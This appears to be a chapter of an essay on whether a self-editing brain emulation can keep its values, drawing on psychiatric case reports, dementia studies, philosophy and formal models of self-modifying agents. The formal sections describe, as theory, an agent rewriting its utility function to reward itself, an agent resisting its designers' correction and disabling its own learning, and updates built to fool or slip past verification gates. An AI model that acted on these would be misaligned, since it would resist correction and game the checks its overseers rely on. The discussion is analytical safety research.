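*Manipulation of mental competence* (2004), a case report by the Dutch psychiatrist Albert Leentjens and colleagues, describes a 62-year-old man with advanced Parkinson's disease. His doctors could take away or restore his judgement by adjusting the electrical stimulation of his brain. Three years earlier, surgeons had implanted electrodes in his subthalamic nucleus, a small structure deep in the brain that helps control movement. The stimulation relieved his movement disorder but also made him manic. He behaved chaotically, had grandiose ideas, ran up serious debts and became mentally incompetent. A mood stabiliser did not help.

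When the doctors adjusted the stimulation, his mood returned to normal and he regained his insight and judgement, but his movement symptoms became so severe that he could not leave his bed. No setting in between controlled both the mania and the movement symptoms. He could live in a nursing home, mentally well but severely disabled, or in a psychiatric ward, manic but able to move about and manage everyday tasks.

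When he was not being stimulated, the doctors considered him competent to decide, and he chose the stimulation and the mania. As he wished, he was then legally committed to a chronic ward of the regional psychiatric hospital. Leentjens, Horstkötter and de Wert (2017), in *Ethische overwegingen bij de behandeling van psychiatrische aandoeningen met diepe hersenstimulatie*, add that the margin between too little stimulation and too much had narrowed as his disease progressed.

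An emulation might adopt the same rule and let its unedited self decide. The rule had a clear advantage in the man's case, since he could understand both options while unstimulated and nobody could attribute his choice to the mania. But it did not protect his judgement, which he knowingly gave up in order to move. If the unedited Anna has the final say, she may likewise decide that a much better memory is worth losing some of her loyalty to Ben.

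He was also in an unusually good position to choose. He had already lived in the manic state, so he may have had some idea of what he was agreeing to, whereas Anna would be choosing before she had ever been the edited person. But he decided while confined to bed. Glannon, in *Stimulating brains, altering minds*, asks whether distress could have impaired his reasoning and finds no obvious sign that it did. Two competent people can also disagree about how much their present state of mind is worth. Glannon contrasts the patient with Sigmund Freud, who had painful mouth cancer for years but refused anything stronger than aspirin until near the end because he wanted to think clearly.

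Glannon compares the man's decision to an advance directive, in which people say how doctors should treat them if they lose the ability to decide. Someone with Alzheimer's disease loses that ability gradually and for good, whereas this man lost it as soon as the stimulation resumed and could regain it whenever the stimulation stopped. But he could not competently change his mind while he was manic. Glannon therefore thinks his doctors should have offered to pause the stimulation later and ask him again, though they would have had to respect a competent refusal.

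The philosopher Felicitas Kraemer has suggested that the patient may have felt more like himself with the stimulation on. Richter (2026), in *The foundational role of autonomy for brain-computer interfaces*, calls this speculative because it rests on Kraemer's interpretation and not on anything the patient said. Richter also considers a harder, hypothetical case in which stimulation leaves a patient competent but makes them treat everyone badly, and they feel authentic doing so. Richter thinks removing the device would be too intrusive, even if the patient had asked for this before treatment. An emulation that left similar instructions could face the same problem, because its edited self might be competent and refuse to follow them.

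### Patients who describe the people they used to be

The Dutch patient's mania had obvious effects, including his debts. Other patients change gradually and don't realise it. Neurologists call a lack of awareness of one's own illness or disability "anosognosia". Joseph Babinski coined the word in 1914 for people who did not know that a stroke had paralysed one side of their body. When a doctor asks them to raise the paralysed arm, some of these patients insist that they have just done so.

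Frontotemporal dementia can also leave people unaware that their character has changed. The disease damages the frontal lobes, among other areas, and patients may become cold, tactless or withdrawn well before they have obvious trouble with memory. Rankin, Baldwin and colleagues (2005), in *Self awareness and personality change in dementia*, measured how aware patients were of such changes. They studied 12 people with the frontal form of the disease, 10 with early Alzheimer's disease and 11 healthy older adults. Each person filled in a questionnaire about their current personality, and a close relative filled it in twice, for how the person was now and how they had been before the illness.

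The researchers compared the answers on eight traits, using a scale on which 10 points equal one standard deviation in the general population. The gap between people's descriptions of themselves and their relatives' current descriptions averaged about 18 points per trait for frontotemporal dementia, 12 for Alzheimer's and 9 for the healthy group. These are the average results for the patients with frontotemporal dementia on four of the traits:

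| Trait | Change since before the illness, according to relatives | Patients' self-rating compared with relatives' current rating | Patients' self-rating compared with relatives' rating for before the illness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aloof and introverted | +21.9 | −20.7 | +1.3 |
| Unassured and submissive | +16.6 | −15.4 | +1.2 |
| Cold-hearted | +10.8 | −15.5 | −4.8 |
| Gregarious and extraverted | −21.4 | +18.8 | −2.6 |

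The last column suggests that these patients were describing their former selves fairly accurately rather than answering at random. On six of the eight traits, their self-ratings were closer to their old personality than to their current one, and on the other two the difference was too small to tell. Rankin and colleagues conclude that the patients had stopped updating the picture of themselves they formed while their self-awareness still worked.

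The groups were small, and the comparison relies on the relatives' ratings being correct, though an exhausted carer may exaggerate how much someone has changed. The old personality was also more flattering on most of these traits, so vanity could explain some of the pattern. However, the healthy participants tended to rate themselves slightly more harshly than their relatives rated them, so any such vanity would have to be part of the illness.

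If an edit had this effect on Anna, a questionnaire might not reveal it. She could describe herself as warm and loyal on Monday, edit herself on Tuesday, and truthfully report on Wednesday that she still saw herself that way. Her answers would match because the edit had changed her behaviour without changing her self-image. To detect the change, she would need evidence of how she actually behaved.

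Some changes in the brain do less damage to insight. Relatives reported that the people with Alzheimer's had become much less assertive, and the patients' own ratings largely agreed, although the patients missed some other changes. Rankin and colleagues suggest that early Alzheimer's does less damage to the frontal and emotional circuits that people use to evaluate information about themselves. They call their account of these circuits speculative. If it is right, Anna should worry most about edits to circuits involved in both social feeling and self-assessment, because one edit could change her character and also hide the change from her.

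### What other people notice

Friends and relatives may see a change that the person cannot. Strohminger and Nichols (2015) surveyed 248 friends and relatives of people with frontotemporal dementia, Alzheimer's disease or amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), which mainly affects movement. Most were the patient's spouse or partner. The respondents reported the patient's symptoms, rated how much each trait on a list had changed, and answered four questions about identity, such as whether the patient ever seemed like a stranger.

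Respondents rated how much the patient was still the same person underneath on a scale from 1 to 5. The average was 4.2 for ALS, 3.4 for Alzheimer's and 3.0 for frontotemporal dementia. Differences in disability do not explain these ratings, since respondents reported about the same effect on daily life for all three diseases.

Strohminger and Nichols then estimated how strongly each kind of change predicted a perceived loss of identity when the others stayed the same. They compared the 15 traits most closely related to morality with the 15 least related to it. Change in the moral traits was by far the strongest predictor, with a coefficient of 0.73, meaning that a rise of one standard deviation in moral change went with a rise of 0.73 in perceived identity change, also measured in standard deviations. Loss of language had a coefficient of 0.15. Memory loss, depression and changes in the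 other traits had no measurable effect.

This is encouraging for Anna, because people seem to care most about the sort of change she wants to catch. But the survey does not test how accurately they detect it. The same respondents described the patient and judged whether the patient's identity had changed, and someone who felt they had lost their husband might remember him as kinder than he was. Respondents had also first noticed symptoms an average of eight years earlier. If Anna became slightly less loyal over a week, Ben might just think she was busy.

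### Expecting to stay the same

People may also fail to look for changes in their values because they expect few. Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2013), in *The End of History Illusion*, asked more than 19,000 adults how much they had changed over the past ten years or expected to change over the next ten. They compared the predictions of people of one age with the memories of people ten years older, such as how much 30-year-olds expected to change by 40 with how much 40-year-olds said they had changed since 30.

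In the study of values, 2,717 people rated the importance of ten basic values, such as security, success and pleasure. Some then rated them again as they would have ten years earlier, and others as they expected to ten years later. People predicted less change over the next ten years than people ten years older remembered over the past ten. The gap was smaller among older people but still present in those over 50.

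Nobody followed these people for ten years to check their predictions. Jarrett (2013), in *"The end of history illusion" illusion*, objects that the older group may have remembered more change than had happened. Quoidbach and colleagues had tried to rule this out for personality with a separate survey that tested 3,808 adults twice, about ten years apart. They calculated how closely earlier and later scores agreed, with 1 meaning no change. Agreement was 0.52 for the adults tested twice, 0.51 when people recalled their earlier personality and 0.65 when they predicted their later one. This suggests that people remembered about the right amount of change but predicted too little, although the separate survey used a different personality questionnaire. The researchers made no such check for values.

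The older group could also have changed more than they remembered. In Goethals and Reckman's experiment, the students whose views on bussing changed remembered having held their new opinion all along. If people do the same with their values, the older group would have reported too little change, and the true gap would be larger.

Jarrett raises a second problem, which is that people may expect to change without knowing in which direction. Suppose Anna rates the importance of success at 5 out of 10, and thinks that in ten years she is equally likely to rate it at 3 or 7. Her best single prediction is the average, 5, which counts as no change. Yet she is certain to change by 2. In general, if c is her current score and p is her uncertain future score,

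|c − E(p)| ≤ E|c − p|

where E means the average over all the possibilities. The predictions measure the left side of this formula and the memories measure the right side, so perfectly reasonable people could appear to suffer from the illusion.

To meet this objection, Quoidbach and colleagues asked another 1,163 people simply how much they had changed, or would change, "as a person", and the gap remained. They also asked 7,130 people whether five things, including their best friend and favourite food, had been the same ten years earlier or would be the same ten years later. People should remember such facts fairly well, and those looking ahead again predicted less change than those looking back reported. But this result has a version of the same problem. If each of the five things has a 40 percent chance of changing, the best guess for each is "the same", so a sensible person would predict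 no changes even though two of the five will change on average.

Later critics compared average life satisfaction over time, and Quoidbach et al. (2020) replied that averages hide individual change, since one person's rise can cancel another's fall. *Normative based beliefs as a basis for perceived changes in personality traits* offers a different explanation, that people rely on their beliefs about normal ageing. In its first study, adults aged 18 to 40 thought that they had become more open and extraverted but did not expect this to continue, which roughly matches how those traits develop. *Personality traits are less stable than people think* (2026) still holds that people expect their personalities to stay relatively fixed, despite good evidence that personalities keep developing.

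The evidence that people underestimate changes in their values is therefore suggestive but fairly weak, and it concerns ordinary life, where values usually change slowly. Even so, it gives Anna little reason to trust her feeling that she will always be loyal to Ben. If she relied on that feeling, she might not check after an edit.

### Whether a change that one endorses is a loss

If Anna does notice a change and is happy with it, perhaps nothing has gone wrong. One reader of Yudkowsky's 2009 essay argued that people's values change all the time without editing, and that people tend to be pleased because they judge themselves by their new values and see improvement. The reader expected emulations to feel the same about changes caused by upgrades.

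Another reader replied that a person who deleted their empathy would not miss it afterwards, but that nobody would choose this beforehand. Someone who deleted their intelligence would have no regrets either. In a separate online discussion of uploading, one participant guessed that about 70 percent of people's approval of their past changes is tautological, because people necessarily value what they now value. The participant guessed that another 20 percent comes from a habit of justifying past decisions, and that only the remaining 10 percent reflects changes the earlier self would also have approved of.

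Those percentages have no data behind them, but the reasoning is sound. Suppose Anna would endorse 95 percent of good changes to her values and 90 percent of bad ones, because she would judge both by her new values. If good and bad changes are equally common, her endorsement raises the probability that a change was good from 50 percent to only about 51 percent. She would regret the other 5 percent of good changes and 10 percent of bad ones, so a change she regrets is twice as likely to be bad as good. These figures are invented too, but regret is more informative than endorsement whenever a mind endorses nearly every change to its values.

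The philosopher Elizabeth Harman made a related point in 2009 about the thought "I'll be glad I did it". Parents who decide against treating their baby's deafness may later be glad of their decision, because they love the person their child has become. Their gladness is reasonable, but it does not show that they decided correctly.

The same argument weakens the earlier self's disapproval, which comes just as automatically from the old values. A man who grew up despising foreigners and later marries one would have horrified his younger self, but few people would call the change a loss. If every change that the earlier self would reject counted as damage, nobody could improve in a way they did not already want.

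One way to choose between the two selves is to look at how the change happened. The man who married a foreigner can say what he learned about her and why his old opinions were mistaken, and the same experience might persuade someone with his old values. If Anna loses interest in Ben because an edit altered her dopamine receptors, she has learned nothing about him. She may still give a reason, such as that he was always demanding, and the choice blindness experiments suggest she could sincerely believe it.

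This test does not settle every case, because a change that begins with a drug or an electrode can be welcome. Leentjens and colleagues point out that illnesses such as anorexia and obsessive-compulsive disorder may already have distorted a person's identity, so a change after brain stimulation could be a benefit. They think the important question is whether the patient experiences the change as disruptive or liberating. This seems right for a patient whose symptoms have oppressed them for years. But it gives the decision back to the later self, and people with frontotemporal dementia may not experience any disruption.

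Pugh, Maslen and Savulescu (2017), in *Deep Brain Stimulation, Authenticity and Value*, distinguish authentic traits from authentic values and prefer to judge authenticity by a person's values over time instead of at a single moment. On an approach like theirs, Anna's indifference to Ben would look suspicious if it clashed with everything else she has cared about for thirty years. But a broad enough edit might change those other values too, and her indifference would no longer clash with them.

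A better question is whether the earlier Anna would have approved of the change if she had known everything the later Anna knows. An emulation with a reference copy of its earlier self could ask that copy, but ordinary people can only guess because their earlier selves no longer exist.

### Choosing to become someone with different preferences

Anna might try to settle the matter before the edit by deciding whether she wants to become the person it would produce. The philosopher L. A. Paul argues in *Transformative Experience* (2014) that the usual method of making decisions fails for some choices of this kind. In that method, a person multiplies the value of each possible outcome of an option by its probability, adds up the results and picks the option with the highest total.

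According to Paul, an experience is transformative if it teaches people something they could not have known without having it, such as what it is like to see colour, and also changes what they care about. Paul's most famous examples are having a first child and becoming a vampire. Someone who has never been a vampire cannot work out how good it would feel, so they cannot assign it a value when deciding whether to become one. They also do not know whether to use their current preferences or their later ones, since a person who now finds drinking blood disgusting may love it afterwards.

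Asking existing vampires does not obviously help. Even if they all say that being a vampire is wonderful and that they would never go back, the bite may have given them the preferences that make them so enthusiastic. Anna would have the same difficulty if a friend who had made the edit she was considering recommended it.

Paul suggests that people ask whether they want to discover what the new life is like and who they will become, instead of trying to predict whether they will enjoy it. Either choice can be reasonable, depending on whether the person values that discovery. This works well enough for an adventurous emulation. It is less useful to one that mainly wants to keep its present values, because that emulation already has a reason to refuse any transformative edit, whatever it would discover.

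Richard Pettigrew, another philosopher, thinks that the usual method can survive. In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), he proposes that people treat their future preferences as one more thing they are uncertain about, and give weight to the preferences of both their present and their future selves. Suppose an edit would make Anna love mathematics and lose interest in her friends. She now values that life at 3 and her unedited life at 8, but after the edit she would value her new life at 9. If she gives her present self a weight of w and her later self the rest, the edited life is worth

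3w + 9(1 − w) = 9 − 6w.

Without the edit, her later self would agree with her present one, so the unedited life is worth 8 whatever the weights. With equal weights, the edited life is worth 6 and she should refuse the edit. She should accept it only if she gives her present self a weight of less than one sixth.

This makes the disagreement clearer, but someone still has to choose the weight, and Anna's present and future selves would probably choose differently. The calculation also treats a 9 from the edited Anna as equal to a 9 from the present one. If the edit simply made her more enthusiastic about everything, her higher score would be a poor reason to accept it.

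Both philosophers mainly discuss people who know they face a transformative choice. Prospective parents expect a child to change their lives, even if they cannot imagine how. But Anna may think she is only improving her working memory, so she may never ask whether she wants to become someone who cares less about Ben.

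## What mathematical models of self-modification show

Anna's oversight about her working memory has a counterpart in a mathematical model of self-modifying agents. In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) tried to prove Omohundro's informal argument for goal preservation. They found that it holds for agents that evaluate edits in one particular way, but fails for two other kinds that a designer could easily build by mistake.

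### An agent that chooses its own successor

In the standard model, an agent and its environment take turns. The agent acts, observes what happens, and acts again. Its policy is a complete rule for choosing actions, covering every history it might find itself in. Its utility function u gives each history a score between 0 and 1. The agent tries to get the highest total score, but later scores count for less:

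s₁ + γs₂ + γ²s₃ + …

Here s₁ is the score at the first step, s₂ the score at the second, and so on. The discount factor γ is between 0 and 1, as in the formula for dopamine signals. If γ is 0.9, a score of 1 counts as 1 now, 0.9 at the next step and about 0.35 ten steps from now. An agent that scored 1 at every step forever would get the highest possible total, 1/(1 − γ), which is 10.

In a model by Everitt and colleagues, every action has two parts. The first affects the world, and the second selects the policy that the agent will follow at the next step. In another version, the second part instead selects the utility function that the agent will pursue next. An agent can stay as it is by selecting its current policy or utility function again. The model deliberately exaggerates agents' abilities by letting them make any change at any step. If an agent with that much freedom still keeps its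 goals, one with less freedom should too.

### Three ways to value an edit

The agent has to put a value on each action, including the edit that comes with it. Let u and π be its present utility function and policy, and u′ and π′ the ones it would have after the edit. Let h be the history once the agent has acted and seen the result, and V(h, π) the value of everything after that if the agent follows π. E is the average over the observations the agent expects.

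| Agent | Value of an action | Judges the future by | Expects later choices to come from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | E[u′(h) + γV(h, π)] | its future goals | its present policy |
| Ignorant | E[u(h) + γV(h, π)] | its present goal | its present policy |
| Realistic | E[u(h) + γV(h, π′)] | its present goal | its future policy |

Everitt and colleagues illustrate the difference with an agent that plays chess through a text interface and scores points for winning. A bug lets it enter a command that replaces its utility function with one that always gives 1. Suppose the agent averages 0.6 per step when it tries to win, and a successor that didn't try to win would average 0.1. With γ at 0.9, continuing to play properly is worth 6.

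The hedonistic agent judges the future by the new function, so it values the command at 10 and enters it. In the worst case, it then cares only about surviving to keep receiving perfect scores. The ignorant agent assumes that it will go on playing as it does now, so it expects 6 whether or not it enters the command. It is indifferent to the command, and also to edits that would wreck its ability to play. The realistic agent foresees that its successor would stop trying. It expects 0.6 for the present step and 0.1 for each step after that, which comes to 0.6 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.5, so it doesn't enter the command.

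An emulation would be reasoning hedonistically if it accepted any edit that would leave it satisfied. Anna is closer to the ignorant agent, because she judges the edit by her current values but assumes the edited Anna will treat Ben as she does now.

### Why the realistic agent keeps its goals

The proof applies Omohundro's reasoning one step at a time. If the agent's present policy is as good as any by its original utility function, the agent will select only a successor that is as good as that policy in every situation that might arise. The same reasoning applies to the successor's choice of its own successor.

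The agent can still edit its own code, for example to run faster, as long as it goes on choosing equally well. Bill Hibbard showed in 2012 that at least one of the best policies never modifies itself. Everitt and colleagues later proved that all the best policies make only harmless changes, even if they settle ties at random. The guarantee covers only situations the agent can reach, so a successor might be set to behave terribly in circumstances that never arise.

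Everitt and colleagues admit that part of this is "nearly tautological", because they define the realistic agent as one that maximises its original utility while correctly predicting its successors. The theorem is useful mainly because it shows that goal preservation depends on these two conditions. An agent that fails to predict its successors correctly, or judges outcomes by a goal other than its original one, may have no reason to protect the goal it started with.

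### What the proof assumes

The agent in the proof can use its utility function to score any imagined history. It also knows exactly what each edit does, because choosing an edit means naming the resulting policy. Everitt and colleagues call relaxing the assumption that the agent has this knowledge of its edits an important next step, ideally by letting the agent learn what they do.

The proof also assumes that the agent always finds the best action, that nobody else edits it, and that edits affect its utility and the world only through the actions they lead to. All of these assumptions could fail for an emulation. Anna might care about remaining unedited for its own sake, Ben might treat her differently once he heard about the edit, and the company running her might change her settings.

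An agent can use its utility function without stating it in words or knowing where it is stored, as long as it scores imagined futures correctly. Anna recoils when she imagines hearing that Ben is in hospital and then going back to her crossword. If her reactions to imagined futures were always right, they could serve as u. But to reject the memory edit, she must also know that the edited Anna would go back to the crossword, and she cannot work that out from a list of new connection strengths. In this model, the main obstacle for an emulation that can recognise its values but not state them is predicting what a modification would lead it to do.

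Even a perfect realistic agent will resist its designers' attempts to correct it if they gave it the wrong utility function. If they intended the function to change as the agent learned more about what was worth wanting, the agent will prefer to modify itself so that it no longer learns. An emulation that treated its current best guess about its values as its utility function would lock in any mistakes in that guess.

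### Agents that are slightly imperfect

No real mind chooses perfectly, so *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) examines what happens to the theorem if an agent is a little worse than perfect. It measures how much value the agent could lose from step t onwards, compared with the best it could do from there. Two of its results matter most for an emulation.

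The first concerns an agent that chooses slightly wrongly. At the start, its expected total is within a small amount ε of the best possible. If it can modify itself, its worst-case loss at step t is

min(ε/γ^(t−1), 1/(1 − γ)).

The second concerns an agent that chooses perfectly but has a slightly wrong utility function. Here ε is the largest amount by which its score for any history differs from the correct one. Its worst-case loss is

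2ε/(1 − γ),

which does not depend on t. These are the losses if ε is 0.01 and γ is 0.9:

| Step | Slightly wrong choices | Slightly wrong utility function |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.2 |
| 10 | 0.026 | 0.2 |
| 20 | 0.074 | 0.2 |
| 30 | 0.21 | 0.2 |
| 50 | 1.75 | 0.2 |
| 67 | 10 | 0.2 |

The agent that chooses slightly wrongly starts with a much smaller possible loss. Its possible loss passes the other agent's at step 30 and reaches the maximum of 10 at step 67, when it may get nothing it originally wanted. The two agents aren't strictly comparable, because ε is a total in one formula and an error per step in the other. But if both start with a possible loss of 0.2, the one that chooses slightly wrongly can lose everything even sooner, by step 39.

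The second formula comes from adding up the errors. If every score may be wrong by 0.01, the agent may misjudge the total value of a policy by 0.01/(1 − 0.9), or 0.1. It may then overrate a bad policy by 0.1, underrate the best one by 0.1, and lose 0.2 by choosing the bad one. The agent is a perfect realistic agent with respect to its slightly wrong function and protects that function from further change, so the loss doesn't grow.

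Tětek and colleagues found the same stability in perfect optimisers with slightly wrong beliefs about the world or too much impatience. Wrong beliefs can still cause a sizeable loss. An agent whose probabilities for its next observation are off by up to one percentage point may lose up to about 1.65 of the possible 10.

### How discounting lets the loss grow

The growth in the first formula comes from discounting. A loss of δ that begins at step t counts as only γ^(t−1)δ when discounted back to the first step. The agent's choices at the start are within ε of the best if this discounted loss is at most ε, so δ can be as large as ε/γ^(t−1).

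To show that an agent can come close to this limit, Tětek and colleagues describe one that keeps replacing itself with a slightly different successor. With ε at 0.01 and γ at 0.9, it does everything right for 66 steps and everything wrong from then on. The total loss from the later failures is less than 0.01 when discounted to the first step, but 10 when discounted only to step 67.

An agent that really cares less about later steps has lost almost nothing by its own standards. The result is worrying if the agent discounts only for convenience, for instance because planning for the distant future takes too much computing power. An emulation that wants to keep its values for centuries cares about later steps, so it should not test edits by a standard that nearly ignores them. Heavier discounting makes the possible loss grow faster. If γ is 0.99 instead of 0.9, the agent can't lose everything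 until step 918, but the most it can lose rises from 10 to 100.

The growth would disappear without discounting, over a life with a fixed number of steps. A loss at any later step would count in full at the start, so an agent within ε of the best at the start could never lose more than ε later. But such an agent would be much harder to find, since its choices would have to be almost perfect over its whole life.

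These formulas give worst cases, and an agent may lose its goals far more slowly or keep them. Suppose that each edit permanently lowers the agent's score per step by 0.001. With γ at 0.9, the whole decline, valued from the start, is a loss of only 0.09. The formula allows an agent with that shortfall to fail completely by step 46, but this one takes 1,000 steps. Tětek and colleagues studied worst cases to learn what designers could guarantee, and they suggest that future work should study how likely errors of different sizes are.

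### How far these results apply to an emulation

Suppose Anna writes down what she cares about, gets it slightly wrong, and afterwards judges every edit to herself by the document. She then resembles the agent with the wrong utility function. Her mistakes would cause some loss for as long as she used the document, but the loss would not grow. This holds only if the error is small in every situation. If the document leaves out loyalty, following it might make her misjudge some situations by 0.5, and the limit on her loss becomes 2 × 0.5/0.1 = 10, which is no protection. She would also have to follow the document perfectly, including when she worked out what an edit would do.

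If Anna keeps misjudging what her edits do, she is closer to the agent that chooses slightly wrongly than to the one with false beliefs. Her mistake is a false belief, but the reassuring results for false beliefs cover only beliefs about how the world responds to the agent. In the model, the agent always knows exactly what policy it is selecting, whereas an emulation that misunderstands an edit may pick the wrong successor.

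The model resembles Anna's case only loosely. A single shortfall at the start is enough to produce the formula's whole curve, so the formula does not describe small mistakes accumulating. Anna's edits might do less damage than the formula allows, or her initial error might be so large that the formula guarantees her nothing. Each agent in the model also has an explicit utility function that stays the same while its policy deteriorates, but one of Anna's edits could change the reactions she uses to judge her policy.

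Tětek and colleagues also assume that nobody corrects the agent from outside, whereas an emulation might have friends, engineers or a saved copy to consult. Their theorem suggests that regular checks could keep the agent's loss from growing, as long as they used the original standard and counted the future from the moment of the check. If the agent's choices at some later step are again within ε of the best possible from there, its loss at that step is no more than ε, however long it has been editing itself.

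### What Rice's theorem rules out

Realistic agents need to predict their successors, and some people think this is logically impossible. A reader of Yudkowsky's 2009 essay argued that well-known limits on computation prevent an intelligent system from knowing how it would react to everything. The most relevant limit is a theorem that the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. It concerns what programs do, not how their code is written. If some programs have a certain behaviour and others lack it, no procedure can correctly decide, for every program, whether it has that behaviour.

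Yudkowsky replied that nobody can tell, for every possible computation, whether it outputs 5, but people can still know that 2 + 3 = 5. Programmers can choose to work with code they understand. The reader answered that a provably correct upgrade to one part might still not improve the whole system in an unpredictable world. Yudkowsky is right about the theorem, but his reply is only limited reassurance about emulations, because nobody designed the human brain to be easy to verify.

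*The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) applies the same reasoning to a gate, an automatic check that accepts or rejects proposed updates. The paper proves that no gate that always gives an answer can accept every real improvement and reject everything else. For any such gate, it constructs an update that runs the gate on the update's own code, then performs badly if the gate accepts it and well if the gate rejects it, so the gate is wrong either way. The result also holds for gates that make random choices, if they must be right at least two thirds of the time on every update.

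Moser and colleagues point out that their theorems do not cover a gate that consults a human, since such a gate is not a computable procedure. But an emulated human is a program, so the theorems do cover Anna if she has to approve or reject each edit by a deadline. They show only that some possible edit would fool her. An engineer trying to improve her memory has no reason to build an edit that predicts her verdict and does the opposite.

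A gate can also avoid mistakes by being strict. One that rejects every update never accepts a bad one, but a less extreme gate could accept only updates that come with a proof of improvement. Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a self-improving program of this kind, the Gödel machine, in 2003. Moser and colleagues show that such a gate must miss infinitely many real improvements. An emulation might gladly accept that loss for the sake of safety, but it would have difficulty knowing what to prove. A proof that an edit preserves Anna's loyalty needs a precise definition of loyalty, although a proof that faster code gives exactly the same outputs does not.

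### Whether safety can last through many edits

*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) uses Rice's theorem to study whether a property survives a system's next change to itself. For a broad class of editing procedures that can destroy the property in some programs, no algorithm can decide this in every case. Gumbau Mezquita concludes that lasting guarantees are possible only for systems whose behaviour has stopped changing.

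That conclusion is too strong, because Gumbau Mezquita's theorem only rules out a method that works for all programs. It leaves open whether a particular emulation could prove something about its own edits. For example, a program could add 1 to any number it receives and edit itself after each use so that it adds 2, then 3, and so on. Its behaviour never stops changing, but anyone can prove that it will always return an answer. The proof still works even if the same editing procedure would break some other program.

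He also accepts that an exhaustive search can settle whether any one fixed, finite system is safe. An emulation on a computer with limited memory is such a system, so Rice's theorem does not strictly apply to it. But the search would be hopeless, because even if each of a human brain's roughly 100 trillion connections had only two possible strengths, the number of possible settings would have about 30 trillion digits. The practical obstacle for Anna is the amount of computation, which a better understanding of her circuitry could reduce.

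Moser and colleagues show that limits on time and on the number of proposals make perfect gates possible again, but only for what the gate measures within those limits. They describe a series of updates that passes every test while the program gets worse. Suppose a program solves ten tasks correctly but too slowly for the test, so it scores 0. Each update lets the program solve one task in time but makes it fail another. After five updates, the test score has risen from 0 to 5, while the number of tasks the program can solve given enough time has fallen from 10 to 5. Similarly, if Anna tested each edit for an afternoon, she could steadily lose the kind of loyalty that shows only over years. Moser and colleagues recommend occasionally repeating the evaluation with a longer time limit.

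Edits may also damage a system's ability to learn from its mistakes. *On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (2025) describes how edits that bring an immediate benefit can conflict with the conditions that learning requires. If an agent makes itself flexible enough to fit any set of examples, it can learn little about new cases from a few examples. Suppose an edit allowed Anna to treat 1,000 social situations as entirely separate. If Ben corrected her in 20 of them, she would learn nothing about the other 980. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) applies the same reasoning to human feedback, which may stop working if self-editing can increase an agent's flexibility without limit. An emulation that relies on other people to correct its values therefore also has to protect its ability to learn from them.

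### Whether a mind can fully explain itself

In *The Sensory Order* (1952), the economist Friedrich Hayek gave a different argument for a limit on self-knowledge. He held that explaining something means building a model of it in the brain, and that building a model is a form of classification. He also argued that anything that classifies objects must be more complex than those objects. On this argument, a brain cannot fully explain its own workings, because it would have to be more complex than itself.

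Hayek's argument depends on counting. If an object either has or lacks each of ten properties, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible combinations, and a device that responds differently to each needs 1,024 responses. Similarly, a machine that sorts objects by length needs many possible responses, even though each object has only one length. His other example is a calculator whose largest number is 999,999,999. It can reach that number by adding two different numbers in 500,000,000 ways, and nearly as many pairs add up to the number just below, so the number of different operations it can perform is larger than any number it can display.

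Hayek thought people could understand the general principle on which their brains work without being able to predict in detail what they will do, much as someone can understand how waves form but not foresee the shape of a particular wave. That might be enough for Anna to know which kinds of edit are likely to affect her motives, but not whether a particular edit will end her friendship with Ben.

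*Granice wyjaśnienia* (2013), a Polish article on the limits of explanation, broadly approves of Hayek's reasoning but stresses that it rests on very strong assumptions. One doubtful step goes from classifying every possible object to explaining a particular one. A machine that sorts objects of any length must be able to handle all of them, but Anna has to understand only her own brain. It is also hard to compare complexity by counting responses, because a device can represent all 1,024 combinations of ten properties with ten switches rather than 1,024 separate parts.

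Computer science provides a clearer counterexample to the idea that nothing can contain a complete account of itself. By the recursion theorem, a program can hold a full description of its own code. Moser and colleagues use the same theorem to build their troublesome updates. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) proves that certain programs of this kind can rewrite any part of themselves while keeping the description up to date. Size alone therefore does not prevent a system from representing itself, although a complete description is not an explanation in Hayek's sense.

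Hayek's limit also applies to what a person can work out "by means of the same brain". Anna could use a larger computer, much as the owner of Hayek's calculator could count its operations on paper. She might also give the checking program more time than the edited mind it examines. Moser and colleagues show that this kind of advantage makes their self-referential updates fail, because an update that has to run the entire check inside itself runs out of time before it finishes.

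Anna may not need a detailed prediction. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) points to research on how an agent could justify trusting a successor that it cannot fully simulate. A beginner at chess can be confident that a grandmaster will beat them without foreseeing a single move, because they know that the grandmaster is trying to win and is a much better player. Anna could trust a cleverer version of herself in the same way if she knew that it still cared about Ben, but she cannot tell from the edit whether it would.

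## Keeping values without being able to state them

Anna cannot tell from a list of new connection strengths whether her edited self would still care about Ben. But she could make the edit on a copy of herself, tell the copy that Ben is in hospital, and see what it does. If it goes back to its crossword, she can reject the edit without defining loyalty or finding it in her circuitry. This directly challenges step 5 of the argument, the claim that a mind can guard only what it can specify.

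### Whether guarding a value requires specifying it

In *Why would an AI try to figure out its goals?*, a 2011 online discussion, one participant argued that an agent has to work out its own goals before it can build a successor. When challenged, the participant made the weaker claim that the successor's goals only have to be close enough to the original agent's, and added that the original does not have to prove that they are.

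This is enough to refute step 5 if guarding a value only means that the value survives. But it gives Anna no method, so she would have to rely on luck. Another participant described a device that suggests a method. A program could contain a sealed checker that receives a proposed action and answers only yes or no, and the rest of the program could act on the answers without access to how the checker works. Anna's brain already does something like this. When she imagines ignoring Ben, she recoils and rules it out without knowing how her brain produced the recoil.

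Koch (2026), in *What Does a System Modify When It Modifies Itself?*, distinguishes having a description of a part of oneself from being able to change that part. Brains adjust their synapses all day without any description of them, and a person can learn from a brain scan about a feature they cannot alter. Koch doesn't discuss protecting parts from change, but if a system can change something it cannot describe, it could presumably also protect something it cannot describe.

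Koch adds a condition that matters more to Anna. Any definite judgement about a change requires a standard that stays fixed during the comparison, though that standard can be as inexplicit as a person's reactions. An edit may alter the reactions Anna judges with, so she needs a standard that the edit cannot change. She could leave her own circuitry alone, store an unedited copy, prepare tests in advance, or rely on other people.

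### Running faster instead of editing

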